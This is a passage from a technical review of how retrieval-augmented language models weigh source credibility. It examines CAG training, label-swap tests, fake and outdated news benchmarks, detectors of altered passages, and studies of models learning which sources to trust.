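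In the third row, swapping the labels should reverse the answer, because only the labels separate the two passages. CAG is designed for this situation. Training on both versions with the same verdict marked correct would teach a model to ignore the labels, because each label is right in one copy and wrong in the other. That makes labels uninformative in the training data, but they are useful evidence in any system where they are mostly accurate.

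The last two rows weaken one of Su and colleagues' arguments. They found that 74% of the reversals by Qwen3-4B after RL were on claims with HIGH sources and no LOW ones. Since the swap lowers all the HIGH sources together, they conclude that weighing the evidence by reliability could not explain these reversals. But such claims can also have MEDIUM or UNKNOWN sources, whose labels the swap doesn't change. If a MEDIUM source disagrees with a HIGH one, the swap can rightly change which of them prevails. A strong prior belief can also justify a reversal, even when there is only one source. Some of the reversals may therefore be reasonable, but the results don't show how many.

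The right response also depends on what "low credibility" means. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two Bayesian models of testimony, which differ on whether a reader should ignore the least reliable sources or treat their claims as evidence for the opposite. If "low" marks a source whose claims should count as evidence for the opposite, relabeling even a single passage can justify reversing the model's answer. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) also compares these models and finds subtle differences in their assumptions and behaviour.

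Collins and colleagues found that people also revise their opinion of a source after hearing what it says, trusting it less after an unexpected claim. This suggests a problem with strictly separating the roles of text and label, because a bizarre passage with a high-credibility label should make a reader doubt both.

Labels that may be wrong deserve less trust, but usually shouldn't be ignored. Suppose 20% of passages labelled "high" are really low, and 20% of those labelled "low" are really high. Passages labelled high are then right with probability 0.83, and those labelled low with probability 0.62. If a high passage and a low passage conflict, the probability that the high passage's answer is right falls from 0.88 with accurate labels to 0.75, so that answer is still preferable. Labels become worthless only at a 50% error rate. An attacker is more dangerous than random error because they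 can alter just the labels that matter. If a system is exposed to such attacks, it may be better to keep labels from influencing the verdict, despite the lost information.

### What would a sound test include?

Swapping the labels isn't enough to reveal whether a model simply follows them, so a good test also needs cases where the passages labeled low offer the better evidence. Suppose the prompt gives an accuracy of 90% for passages labeled high and 70% for those labeled low. The museum's annual report, written by a person and labeled high, names Finch. The blogs, written by a language model and labeled low, name Hale. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer.

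| Case | Weighs evidence | Follows the label | Avoids machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report against one blog | Finch | Finch | Finch |
| Same texts, labels exchanged | Hale | Hale | Finch |
| Report against five independent blogs | Hale | Finch | Finch |
| Ten-year-old report against a blog quoting this year's appointment notice | Hale | Finch | Finch |
| Report rewritten by a model, blog by a person | Finch | Finch | Hale |

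The third and fourth cases show whether a model just follows the label, because in both the passages labeled low-credibility are more likely to be right. In the third, five independent blogs that are each right 70% of the time outweigh the report by 7.7 to 1. In the fourth, a reader can see from the content that the blog is better evidence on this question.

Testing for the opposite failure requires separate cases in which the trusted source is wrong. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Hedged wording had less effect in the five open models where they varied it. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since "verified" is a strong claim. But a model that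 is 95% sure of its answer to a two-way question should keep it when a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, because the odds still favour the model's answer by about 2 to 1. A test should therefore record how sure the model was before it saw the source.

Kumar and Chopra also removed a pattern of internal activity linked to endorsement by a source in three open model families, which reduced agreement with the wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 points. Removing the pattern linked to endorsement by the user had much less effect. A similar experiment on a CAG model could show how much of its behaviour depends on the label, though the result would be hard to interpret without also checking cases where the trusted source is right.

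Invented facts, like those in the tables that Schuster and colleagues used, avoid the problem of prior knowledge. Schuster and colleagues presented each pair of tables in both orders so that a preference for the first table couldn't be mistaken for a preference for its source. They also measured each model's answer with no source named, and counted only the change when the sources were added. This cleanly measures how much weight a label has, but it can't show whether a model overrides the label when the text gives it good reason to, because the tables were designed to contain no such reason.

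Abstentions should be counted separately from wrong answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) recommends testing models on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that don't address the question, and it separates how often a model answers from how often those answers are wrong. A model that answers 80% of questions and gets 10% of those wrong makes an error on 8% of all questions. A model that answers only 50% and gets 14% of those wrong makes an error on 7%, so its overall error rate is lower even though its answers are less reliable.

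The test also needs controls for the text itself, because a model that ignores labels may rely on some other surface feature. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that adding a description of methods and statistics to one source's claim made that claim the dominant influence among several sources, and that impossible statistics had nearly as much effect as valid ones. Su and colleagues left website names visible, so a model could rely on "ice.gov" even when it was marked LOW. Repeating the test with the names hidden would separate the effect of the label from any associations the model already has with the site.

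Several training runs are also necessary. In Su and colleagues' early experiments, one reward scheme seemed to cut confident verdicts on weakly supported claims by more than 10 points in a single run, but the effect disappeared across five runs.

The passage labeled low-credibility has to be right often enough in the test to affect the score. If it is right in 2% of conflicts, a model that always follows the label scores 98%, and a better model can gain at most two points. If it is right in 30%, the label follower scores 70%, and a model that uses dates, quoted documents and independent agreement can do much better. The same test could then compare two models, one trained on conflicts where the low-credibility passage was right 5% of the time and one where it was right 30% of the time. The second model should give these passages more weight if the models learned how reliable they are, but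 the two would behave the same if they learned only to follow the label.

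## Does the discounting carry over to new domains and new kinds of source?

The discounting carries over in part. On outdated news, CAG models trained only on relevance labels beat every untrained model given the same labels. On fake news, the results depended heavily on the base model. CAG-Mistral, trained from Mistral-7B, did well, but CAG-7B did no better than its control when half the articles were fake. In a separate study, Schuster and colleagues trained a model to resist being swayed by repetition, and the resistance carried over to types of source absent from training. But they aimed to preserve the model's existing preferences between sources, so their result doesn't show that a model can learn which sources to distrust and apply the lesson elsewhere.

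### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a model has learned from questions about museums to give travel blogs less weight than annual reports. A question about who runs a hospital would be a new topic. A travel blog that wasn't in the training data would be a new source, and a podcast transcript would be a new type of source. The reason for low credibility could also change. For example, low-credibility sources might have been off topic in training but be outdated or fabricated in use.

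When labels are accurate, a model can handle new topics and sources fairly easily, because the words "low credibility" are the same whoever wrote the passage. New reasons for giving that label are harder for a model that weighs evidence, because they can change how often the labeled passages are right. If those passages were often right in training, the model will trust fabricated ones too much. A model that simply follows the label doesn't have this problem.

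### From off-topic passages to outdated news

Pan and colleagues tested this kind of change with 321 questions about recent events. The labels in this test depended on a passage's age as well as its relevance, while the training labels depended only on relevance. The training data includes questions about news articles, so news was not a new topic. For each question, they used Google to find three relevant articles and four distracting ones, and they varied the noise ratio from 40% to 80%. The table shows exact match (EM) percentages.

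| Model and method | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, labels | 57.0 | 54.5 | 48.6 |
| Control, labels | 68.5 | 65.7 | 58.9 |
| Control, reranking | 77.9 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| ChatGPT, labels | 77.3 | 75.7 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels | 80.4 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, reranking | 82.6 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| CAG-7B, labels | 85.0 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| CAG-13B, labels | 86.0 | 86.3 | 82.9 |
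| CAG-Mistral, labels | 83.2 | 84.4 | 83.5 |

The trained models clearly outscore the untrained ones when most of the articles are bad. At 80% noise, CAG-7B scored 14.7 points more than the best untrained model with labels. Its score fell by 2.4 points between the lowest and highest noise ratios, while that of Mistral-7B-Instruct with labels fell by 12.5. The three CAG models scored within a point of each other, despite their different base models.

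The control trained on the same questions as CAG-7B. It did better with reranked passages than with labels, but even then it finished 10.6 points behind CAG-7B at 80% noise. So practice at answering questions doesn't explain the whole result, though CAG's longer outputs may have helped, as on the open-domain sets.

Some simpler methods come close to CAG-7B. At the highest noise ratio, ChatGPT scored 80.6% when prompted to reason about the content and credibility of each passage, which is 2.0 points, or about six questions, below CAG-7B. Dropping the low-credibility passages brought Mistral-7B-Instruct almost as close.

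The reason for the low labels was also only partly new. The distracting articles were either irrelevant or outdated, and Pan and colleagues don't score the two groups separately. Many old news articles are about a different event, as with the 2019 food recalls, so a model can reject them as irrelevant, as in training. A better test would use only old passages that closely match the question and give an answer that used to be right, such as the ten-year-old article that names a former director of the Corran Museum.

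The age rule suits fast-moving news. A language model chose how long an article stays current from five options, the longest of which was six months. Under this rule, even an excellent annual report from a museum would fall to "low" after a year, although most museums keep the same director for longer than that. The good results are therefore little evidence of how well the discounting works on subjects where facts change slowly.

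### From off-topic passages to fake news

The fake news test has 480 four-option questions, so guessing should score 25%. All concern news from July 2023 or later, so the June 2023 version of ChatGPT could not have learned the answers in training. Pan and colleagues based each fake on one of the wrong options.

| Model and method | 50% fake | 67% fake | 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, labels | 25.4 | 25.4 | 21.3 |
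| LLaMA-2-70B, labels | 47.1 | 40.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels | 51.5 | 40.2 | 31.5 |
| ChatGPT, passages only | 34.0 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| ChatGPT, labels | 60.4 | 58.8 | 40.8 |
| Control, passages only | 46.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Control, labels | 48.1 | 47.7 | 42 |
| CAG-7B, labels | 47.3 | 46.5 | 44.2 |
| CAG-13B, labels | 52.9 | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| CAG-Mistral, labels | 67.9 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

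CAG-Mistral had the highest score at every ratio, and its lead over ChatGPT with labels grew from 7.5 points to 20.5. But when half the articles were fake, CAG-7B scored 13.1 points lower than ChatGPT with labels, and the control scored within a point of CAG-7B even without labels.

ChatGPT's results also suggest that models can use labels without being trained to. Adding labels to the prompt raised its score by 26.4 points when half the articles were fake and by 33.8 points when two-thirds were.

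Guessing may be too weak a baseline for this test. Each question has one genuine supporting article, and the three ratios are consistent with adding one, two or three fakes. If so, a model that copied the answer from a random article would score about 50%, 33% and 25%. CAG-7B would fall slightly short of this at the lowest ratio and beat it by 19 points at the highest. Its score hardly changes as the number of fakes increases, as expected of a model that gives low-credibility passages very little weight, however many there are.

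Something other than the fakes probably limits CAG-7B's score. None of its training datasets consists of four-option questions, so the test changes the format as well as the reason for the low labels. LLaMA-2-7B, its base model, scored no better than guessing on this test. Even when Pan and colleagues dropped the passages labelled low, including all the fakes, the control scored only 40.8%. CAG-7B's 44% to 47% may therefore be close to the highest score this base model can reach on these questions. Testing each model with only the genuine article would help settle this.

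CAG-Mistral scored 20.6 points higher than CAG-7B when half the articles were fake, though both were trained on the same data. Mistral-7B may be better at this kind of question, since Mistral-7B-Instruct also did far better than LLaMA-2-7B. Pan and colleagues trained a control from LLaMA-2-7B but not from Mistral-7B, so it isn't clear how much of CAG-Mistral's success comes from the labels and explanations and how much from ordinary practice at answering questions.

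One of the comparison scores is also in doubt. The paper's main results give LLaMA-2-70B 43.0% without labels when three-quarters of the articles are fake, but its appendix gives 19.2%. The lower figure is more plausible, because the appendix also gives the model 27.7% and 25.4% at the two lower ratios, and it would be strange for more fake articles to raise its score. If the higher figure were right, an untrained model without labels would be about level with CAG-7B, and adding labels would have lowered its score by 15 points. The two tables also give different scores for the same model with labels on outdated news at 80% noise (53.6% and 61.1%). Neither discrepancy affects the scores of the CAG models.

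### New types of source

CAG's tests change the reason for the credibility label, while Schuster and colleagues changed the type of source between training and testing. They first measured which source types 13 open models already preferred, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional entities. The sources, all invented, were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals.

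A model's preference is how much the probability of one answer changes when the tables name their sources:

preference = *p*(*A* | tables with sources) − *p*(*A* | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives Finch a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.70 when a government agency backs Finch and a social media user backs Hale, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

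Government ranked above newspapers overall, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation number as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

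Models do not reliably follow the sources they say they trust. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences had the same direction as their behaviour but were significantly stronger. In 38, the models stated a significant preference for one source but followed the other when answering questions. A transfer test should therefore measure how sources affect a model's answers rather than ask the model which sources it trusts.

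Repetition could overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media in three ways:

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

Two identical tables were enough to make every model favour social media, even when both came from the same user. When a single table came from two users, the models still chose the government's answer. So the models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of users. An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but it fully restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model.

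Schuster and colleagues then tried to train away the effect in Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. The training data covered 12 fictional entities, with only newspapers and individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with only government and social media sources.

In the main training, Schuster and colleagues used a form of distillation to train the model to answer inputs with a repeat as the original model answered them without it. They then trained it for another 200 steps on inputs without repeats, to restore any preferences that had drifted. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

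| Measure | Government against no source | Government against social media |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government, before | 29.6 | 3.4 |
| Preference for government, after | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| Change caused by a repeat, before | 45.9 | 33.2 |
| Change caused by a repeat, after | 9.55 | 7.2 |
| Preference left after a repeat, before | −16.3 | −29.8 |
| Preference left after a repeat, after | 12.0 | 1.9 |

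The last two rows are simple subtractions, which assume that repetition always shifts the model away from the government source. When the government source was compared with a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and 72.5% of the original preference remained. Before training, repeating the table without a source was enough to make the model favour it, but after training the model still favoured the government source. Against social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, but the remaining preference for the government source is so small that a repeat almost cancels it.

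This is good evidence that resistance to repetition can carry over to new types of source. However, the trained model was also prompted to assess the credibility of the sources when it was tested, while the original model was not. That instruction probably explains some of the improvement. It may also explain why the preference for government over social media nearly tripled, although the aim was to preserve it.

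The result is also weak evidence about whether a model can learn which sources to trust, because Gemma already favoured government sources and wasn't trained to. To test learned discounting, researchers would need training data in which some type of source is often wrong, and would then have to check whether the model also discounts similar types it hasn't seen.

The model may also have learned to ignore agreement between independent sources. In training, a repeated table always came from the same source, so ignoring the copy was always right. After training, the model's responses differed less between two users in separate tables and two users in a shared one. That is an improvement if the users copied each other, but independent users should count separately. Suppose the government source is right with probability 0.9 and each user with probability 0.7. One user who disagrees should lower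 the probability of the government's answer to 0.79, and a second, independent user who also disagrees should lower it to 0.62. A model that treats the second user as a copy of the first would stay at 0.79.

The setting was also very simple. The model had to choose between two answers without writing any reasoning, and the evidence was a set of nearly identical English-language tables. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well there. Duplicates are harder to remove from ordinary search results, because copied stories often have different wording. It is not known whether the trained model would recognise a paraphrase as a repeat.

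### Why test sources must be absent from training

A model can seem to judge credibility when it has only memorised the names of sources. Suppose the same annual report is always right in the training data and the same two blogs are always wrong. The model can learn to trust the report and distrust the blogs without using the labels, the dates or the content. It would do well on new questions that use these three sources, but what it learned wouldn't help it judge a fourth.

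Models that detect unreliable news can score much lower on sites they weren't trained on. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) compared the usual random split, which put articles from the same sites in both the training and test data, with a split by site, in which every test article came from an unfamiliar site. RoBERTa, a language model of that period, scored 96.9% on the random split and 80.4% on the split by site. A much simpler statistical model fell from 77.5% to 67.2%. RoBERTa's score may have fallen further because it was better at recognising patterns particular to each site.

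The researchers also checked directly for memorisation by giving each site an arbitrary label unrelated to its reliability and keeping the random split. A model can do well on this task only by remembering which site has which label. The same check would work for credibility training, with random labels for publishers and new questions about their articles.

In *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?* (2020), every combination of model and features did worse on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones. The models had much more trouble recognising unfamiliar sources that were unreliable than ones that were reliable, a difference that an average score can hide. This is the more dangerous pattern for a system that answers questions, because it would treat a new source of false claims as trustworthy. Models trained on reliable news from the US also did poorly on reliable news from the UK, and vice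 versa. One method narrowed the gap between countries but greatly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar sources, so success at one kind of transfer doesn't guarantee success at another.

These two studies used older models to classify articles, so their figures don't predict how much a current model's performance would drop when answering questions. The reason for separating the sources still applies, even when every passage has a label, because if the publisher's name is visible, the model may learn to rely on it instead of the label.

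The more recent *TRACE* also keeps its training and test sources separate. Its reliability scores, on a scale from 0.1 to 1.0, were off by 0.09 on average for the held-out sources. For articles from unfamiliar domains, such as coverage of the 2024 elections, the average error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for models without the training.

But new sources can still have faults that the model saw in training. *TRACE* made many of its unreliable texts by damaging good ones in eight ways, such as swapping words for their opposites or inserting nonsense. It then multiplied the source's score by a fixed number for each kind of damage. Swapping words for their opposites has a multiplier of 0.4, so an article from a source with a score of 0.9 would get 0.36. The test set has a similar mix of scores, so it probably contains the same kinds of damage. A model could therefore do well on new sources by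 spotting damaged text, which would be little help against false claims in fluent prose. The *TRACE* model's accuracy of 71% to 82% on four outside sets of fact-checked claims is better evidence of transfer, though the model only scores texts and doesn't use the scores to answer questions.

### New questions and new datasets

Many studies keep their test questions out of the training data but don't separate the sources. Mishra and colleagues confirmed that no question appears in both their training data and their benchmark. However, the training data draws on 2,633 websites and the benchmark on 1,431, and large sites such as Wikipedia probably appear in both. Their results therefore show that learning to judge documents carries over to new questions, but are weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar websites.

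The refusal results may also depend on a familiar format. All 128 test questions that the model should refuse come from Trust-Align, which also supplied refusal examples for training. These questions keep Trust-Align's style of web address, while most of the answerable ones come from live web searches, so a model could have learned to refuse whenever it saw that style.

Mishra and colleagues compared answerable questions that the trained models refused with answerable questions they answered. On average, 12% to 20% of the documents supported an answer for the refused questions, compared with 41% to 43% for the answered ones. The models therefore seem to respond to the strength of the evidence and not only to the format. But the comparison doesn't establish how much the format contributed to their success on the Trust-Align questions.

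Su and colleagues come closer to testing a new domain, because their training claims came from CONFACT and SciFact but not from AVeriTeC. Training the 4B model on both versions of the labels cut its changed verdicts by 35% on CONFACT and 13% on AVeriTeC. When the prompt told the model to base its verdict on content, the reductions were 20% and 7%. In percentage points the reductions were much closer, because the model changed more verdicts on AVeriTeC to begin with. So some of the benefit carried over to the new domain, but it was proportionally smaller there.

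A stronger effect in training can also mean weaker transfer, so testing a method only on the change it was trained on can be misleading. Su and colleagues combined this training with their reward for consistent verdicts. When they swapped HIGH and LOW, as in training, the combination reduced changed verdicts by 1.60 percentage points, compared with 1.12 without the reward. But when they lowered HIGH and MEDIUM by one level, which was new to the model, the version with the reward did 0.99 points worse than the version without it.

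A test of new source types also needs unfamiliar sources that deserve trust. Otherwise, a model that distrusts every unfamiliar source will look as if it has learned to discount only the unreliable ones. This is a realistic worry, since *Trust, but Don't Verify* reports that instructions in the prompt made models generally more sceptical instead of more discerning, and suggests a fix may require changes to training.

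*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, provides parallel documents on the same topic from sources in three categories of trustworthiness, each with a web address. The untrustworthy sources include fan fiction and political manifestos, which would give a CAG model a new reason for low credibility. Fan fiction, for example, is on topic and up to date but was never meant as fact. In one task, the model sees only an untrustworthy source and should decline to answer. A model that refuses everything would pass that task but fail another, in which two sources conflict and the model should follow the more trustworthy one.

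## Does it work when passages carry no credibility labels?

Nobody knows whether CAG works without labels. Every CAG score in Pan and colleagues' main results comes from a prompt that includes them. Models trained in other ways can pick out many false passages from the text alone, though they may be detecting signs of editing more than falsehood. Models can also pick up from their training documents which sources to believe, but this affects what they learn from later training, which is different from judging a passage in the prompt.

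### CAG without its labels

All of CAG's training examples have labelled passages, so an unlabelled prompt would be unfamiliar. If the model mainly learned to start from the passage marked high, it wouldn't know where to start. It might keep some of the skill, because the training labels measure relevance and a model can judge relevance from the text. That would help it set aside the article about another museum, but not the page that falsely names Hale as director of the Corran Museum.

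The test would compare CAG-7B with the control on unlabelled prompts, which the control has already been run on. It would take little work, since Pan and colleagues have released their models. The nearest existing result is from fact-checking, where Su and colleagues replaced every label with UNKNOWN. Their results show how many verdicts changed, but not whether the model could still tell good evidence from bad.

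An operator can also avoid the problem by having another model write the missing labels, as *CrEst* does.

### What a model can use instead

A model can check a claim most directly against its own knowledge, but that knowledge is weakest on recent and obscure facts, where retrieval matters most. The model may also favour the wrong passage because, as Pan and colleagues point out, an outdated article may agree with what it learned from old training text.

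Agreement among passages is a poor guide on a single question, where two weak blogs outvote one good report. It is more useful over many questions. Two independent sources with accuracies *r* and *s* agree on a two-way question with probability

*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the museum's report is right 90% of the time and each blog 55%, the report agrees with each blog on 54% of questions, and the blogs agree with each other on 50.5%. These rates are enough to recover the accuracies without knowing a single correct answer, as long as the sources are right more often than wrong. Let *g* be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1, which is 0.08 for the report and either blog and 0.01 for the two blogs. The report's accuracy *r* then satisfies

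2*r* − 1 = √(0.08 × 0.08 / 0.01) = 0.8

so *r* is 0.9.

This calculation fails when sources copy each other. If the second blog copies the first, they always agree, and the same method gives the report an accuracy of 0.54 and the blogs an accuracy of 1. The method also needs tens of thousands of shared questions to tell 50.5% from 50%, though it would need far fewer with better sources. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that weights each source's vote by its estimated reliability, and tests it with four to nine simulated sources. A single prompt with a few passages doesn't contain enough of each source's history to estimate its reliability this way.

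Models make little use of the source's name, although it should also help. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers when a named source made a claim. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at favouring reliable sources. This is consistent with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer governments and newspapers to individuals, because preferring a broad type of source is much easier than telling a reliable source from a merely well-known one.

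The remaining clue is the writing itself, and it is the one that researchers have most directly trained models to use.

### Training a model to spot altered passages

In *Why So Gullible?* (2023), which predates CAG, Hong, Kim and colleagues trained a question-answering model to detect false passages with no labels in its input. They used real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset, with passages from Wikipedia. In some of the passages that contained the answer, they replaced it with a random name, place, date or number of the same type. For example, a passage about Michael Jordan might name Kobe Bryant instead.

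Their answering model, FiD, uses an encoder to read each passage separately, along with the question, and turn it into numbers. A decoder then writes the answer from the numbers for all the passages. Hong and colleagues added a discriminator, a one-layer network that estimates from the encoder's numbers for a passage the probability that the passage is altered. The decoder never receives this estimate, but the parts train together, so the encoder learns to represent altered passages differently, and the decoder can learn to give them less influence.

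The training loss has three terms:

*L* = *L*(answer) + *L*(verdict) + *L*(contrast)

*L*(answer) is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer. *L*(verdict) is −log of the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct verdict on a passage (altered or not), averaged over the passages. *L*(contrast) compares the passages for one question with each other:

*L*(contrast) = −log(sum of exp(*p*) over altered passages / sum of exp(*p*) over all passages)

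where *p* is the discriminator's probability that a passage is altered. Suppose one passage in five is altered. A discriminator that gives every passage a probability of 0.5 has a verdict loss of 0.69 and a contrast loss of 1.61. If it gives the altered passage 0.9 and the others 0.1, the losses fall to 0.11 and 1.03. The purpose of the contrast term is to stop the discriminator from neglecting altered passages because they are in the minority.

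There is little evidence that the contrast term matters. On a sample of 256 questions, the first two terms raised average EM from 38.2% to 43.0%. Adding the contrast term raised it to 44.3%, a gain of about three questions. With 25% of passages altered, adding the contrast term lowered the score slightly.

The table shows EM on the full test set of 1,830 questions.

| Passages altered | FiD alone | FiD with discriminator |
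|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 |
| Average | 45.4 | 49.3 |

The discriminator helps at every level of noise and does no harm when all the passages are genuine, but it recovers only about a fifth to a quarter of the accuracy lost to false passages. The percentages understate how hard the test is, because only about half the passages contained the answer and could be altered. At the highest level, roughly three-quarters of those passages give a false answer. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of noise, and developers of a real system would seldom know what share of its passages are false.

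With 25% of passages altered, the discriminator had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 64.8%. Out of 1,000 passages, it would correctly flag about 162 of the 250 altered ones, miss the other 88, and wrongly flag about 7 unaltered ones. A flag is therefore strong evidence against a passage, but the lack of one is only modest evidence in its favour, since about a quarter of the unflagged passages that contain an answer would still be false, compared with half before the check.

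GPT-3.5 could barely detect altered passages. When prompted to find them, it had a precision of 32.3% and a recall of 51.0%, compared with 25% and 50% for flipping a coin for each passage. Adding the discriminator's verdicts to its prompt raised its average EM from 40.1% to 43.9%, so a small trained detector could help a much larger model. But with 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6% with the passages and verdicts, lower than the 36.8% it scored with no passages.

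### Falsehood or signs of editing?

Hong and colleagues also tested the discriminator on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, after training it only on Natural Questions. With 25% of passages altered, its precision was 90.2% and its recall 58.0%, and answers improved on the altered passages. They take this as evidence that the discriminator doesn't rely on memorisation or shortcuts. The result is evidence against memorisation, because the questions are new, but only weak evidence against shortcuts, because the same procedure altered the passages in both datasets and would leave the same traces.

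Hong and colleagues checked a sample of the swapped passages by hand and found that 27.5% had become incoherent. One says that Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with his wife, Gaye Raymond, because the swap replaced Roy Raymond's name but not his wife's. Another describes a football season that took place "between 1652 and 1674". A model can detect such errors without knowing the correct names or dates.

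The model's design also suggests that the discriminator detects traces of editing. It gets one passage at a time, so it can't detect disagreements between passages. Without passages, FiD answered only 14.7% of the Natural Questions test questions correctly, yet the discriminator caught about 65% of the alterations. Recognising a wrong answer is easier than producing the right one, so the model's stored knowledge may explain more of these catches than the 14.7% suggests, but it probably doesn't explain most of them.

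To make more realistic false passages, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite passages to support a different answer. They retrained the discriminator on similar rewrites by GPT-3.5, so they didn't test whether a discriminator trained on swapped names also works on rewritten passages. In samples of 256 questions, the discriminator raised average exact match from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 50.2% to 55.8% on TriviaQA.

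None of the sampled rewrites had the mismatches that swaps leave behind, and the discriminator still detected rewrites about as well as swaps on Natural Questions (96.6% precision and 63.1% recall with 25% of passages altered). But the prompt told GPT to write in a completely different style from the original. Since the genuine passages came from Wikipedia and GPT wrote the false ones, the discriminator could have done well by recognising GPT's prose. It also transferred less well to TriviaQA, where its recall with 15% of passages altered was 41.7% for rewrites, compared with 57.8% for swaps.

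Hong and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on both kinds of alteration could handle both, and they conclude that a discriminator must be trained on each kind it is meant to handle. A model that detected falsehood itself would have less need for such training, since a claim is equally false whether someone swapped a name or rewrote the paragraph. A very useful control would be to have GPT-4 rewrite genuine passages in a new style without changing the answer. If the discriminator flags these too, it is detecting the rewriting.

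More recent detectors use broader features of the text. *TRACE* prompts the model to assess whether a statement contradicts itself, how many viewpoints it covers and whether it gives evidence a reader could check. These features can expose careless writing even when the model lacks the relevant facts.

### Learning which sources to believe

Another way to manage without labels is for the model to learn from experience which sources tend to be right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random six-character strings as source names so that the model could know nothing about the sources beforehand.

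In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of short text. The first kind starts with a source's tag and states that a made-up alias stands for a famous person. For example, in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the source "qwerty" identifies xyz as Cleopatra. The second kind is a question and answer about an alias, such as what xyz did, with the answer "queen". One source's statements always fit the answers, while the other's never do. If the second source identifies abc as Socrates, the answers about abc describe someone else. Each text is a separate training example, so the model has to connect the statements with the answers itself.

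In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases from the same two sources, without any questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about the new aliases, and it answered more accurately about those from the reliable source. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model predicted the text of both sources' statements equally well. The effect is small but persisted over 20 runs.

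The effect also depends on how reliable the tags are. When each source was right half the time, the tag made no difference, and the gap between the sources widened as the tags became more reliable. When the good source was right 95% of the time and the bad one wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones. It did this even though the training data included five questions and answers about each alias, which were much better evidence than the tag. The model had started to follow the source's reputation against the facts, much as a CAG model might follow a label.

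Larger models show a stronger effect, and among the Pythia models it first becomes noticeable at 1 billion parameters. That may be partly because the task requires some knowledge of history, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. On a simpler task with numbers, a much smaller model trained from scratch showed a weak effect.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model trusts sources according to their records. Some statements in the second stage had a third tag that was new to the model. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these statements than on those from the reliable source, even though that source had always been right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why, and the model did do better on the reliable source's statements when they merged the two stages into one. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable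 source but not to trust the reliable one more than a new one.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) varied the reliability of sources with more natural names, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, and the two sources described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which matched one of the two sources' descriptions. TechNews's reliability was the share of these 40 chatbots for which its description was the match. The model then had to describe the other 20.

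| TechNews's reliability | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

The model clearly learned which source to follow. But the right-hand column shows how often it agreed with TechNews, not how often it was right. When nothing else separates two sources, the best policy is to always follow the more reliable one, so the test can't show whether the model treats a source that is usually right differently from one that is always right. The test also only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, early results were inconclusive.

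*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the results of both studies as the model inferring that one source is more reliable because that would explain patterns in its training data. This fits Berglund and colleagues' results well, but it doesn't explain why a new tag did better than a reliable one.

### Absorbing a document is different from reading one

Both studies concern what a model learns from training documents, which change its weights and are not in the prompt when it later answers. In RAG, the weights stay the same and the passage is in the prompt. The two processes can work quite differently. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the statements in the prompt with the questions, as in RAG, the effect disappeared.

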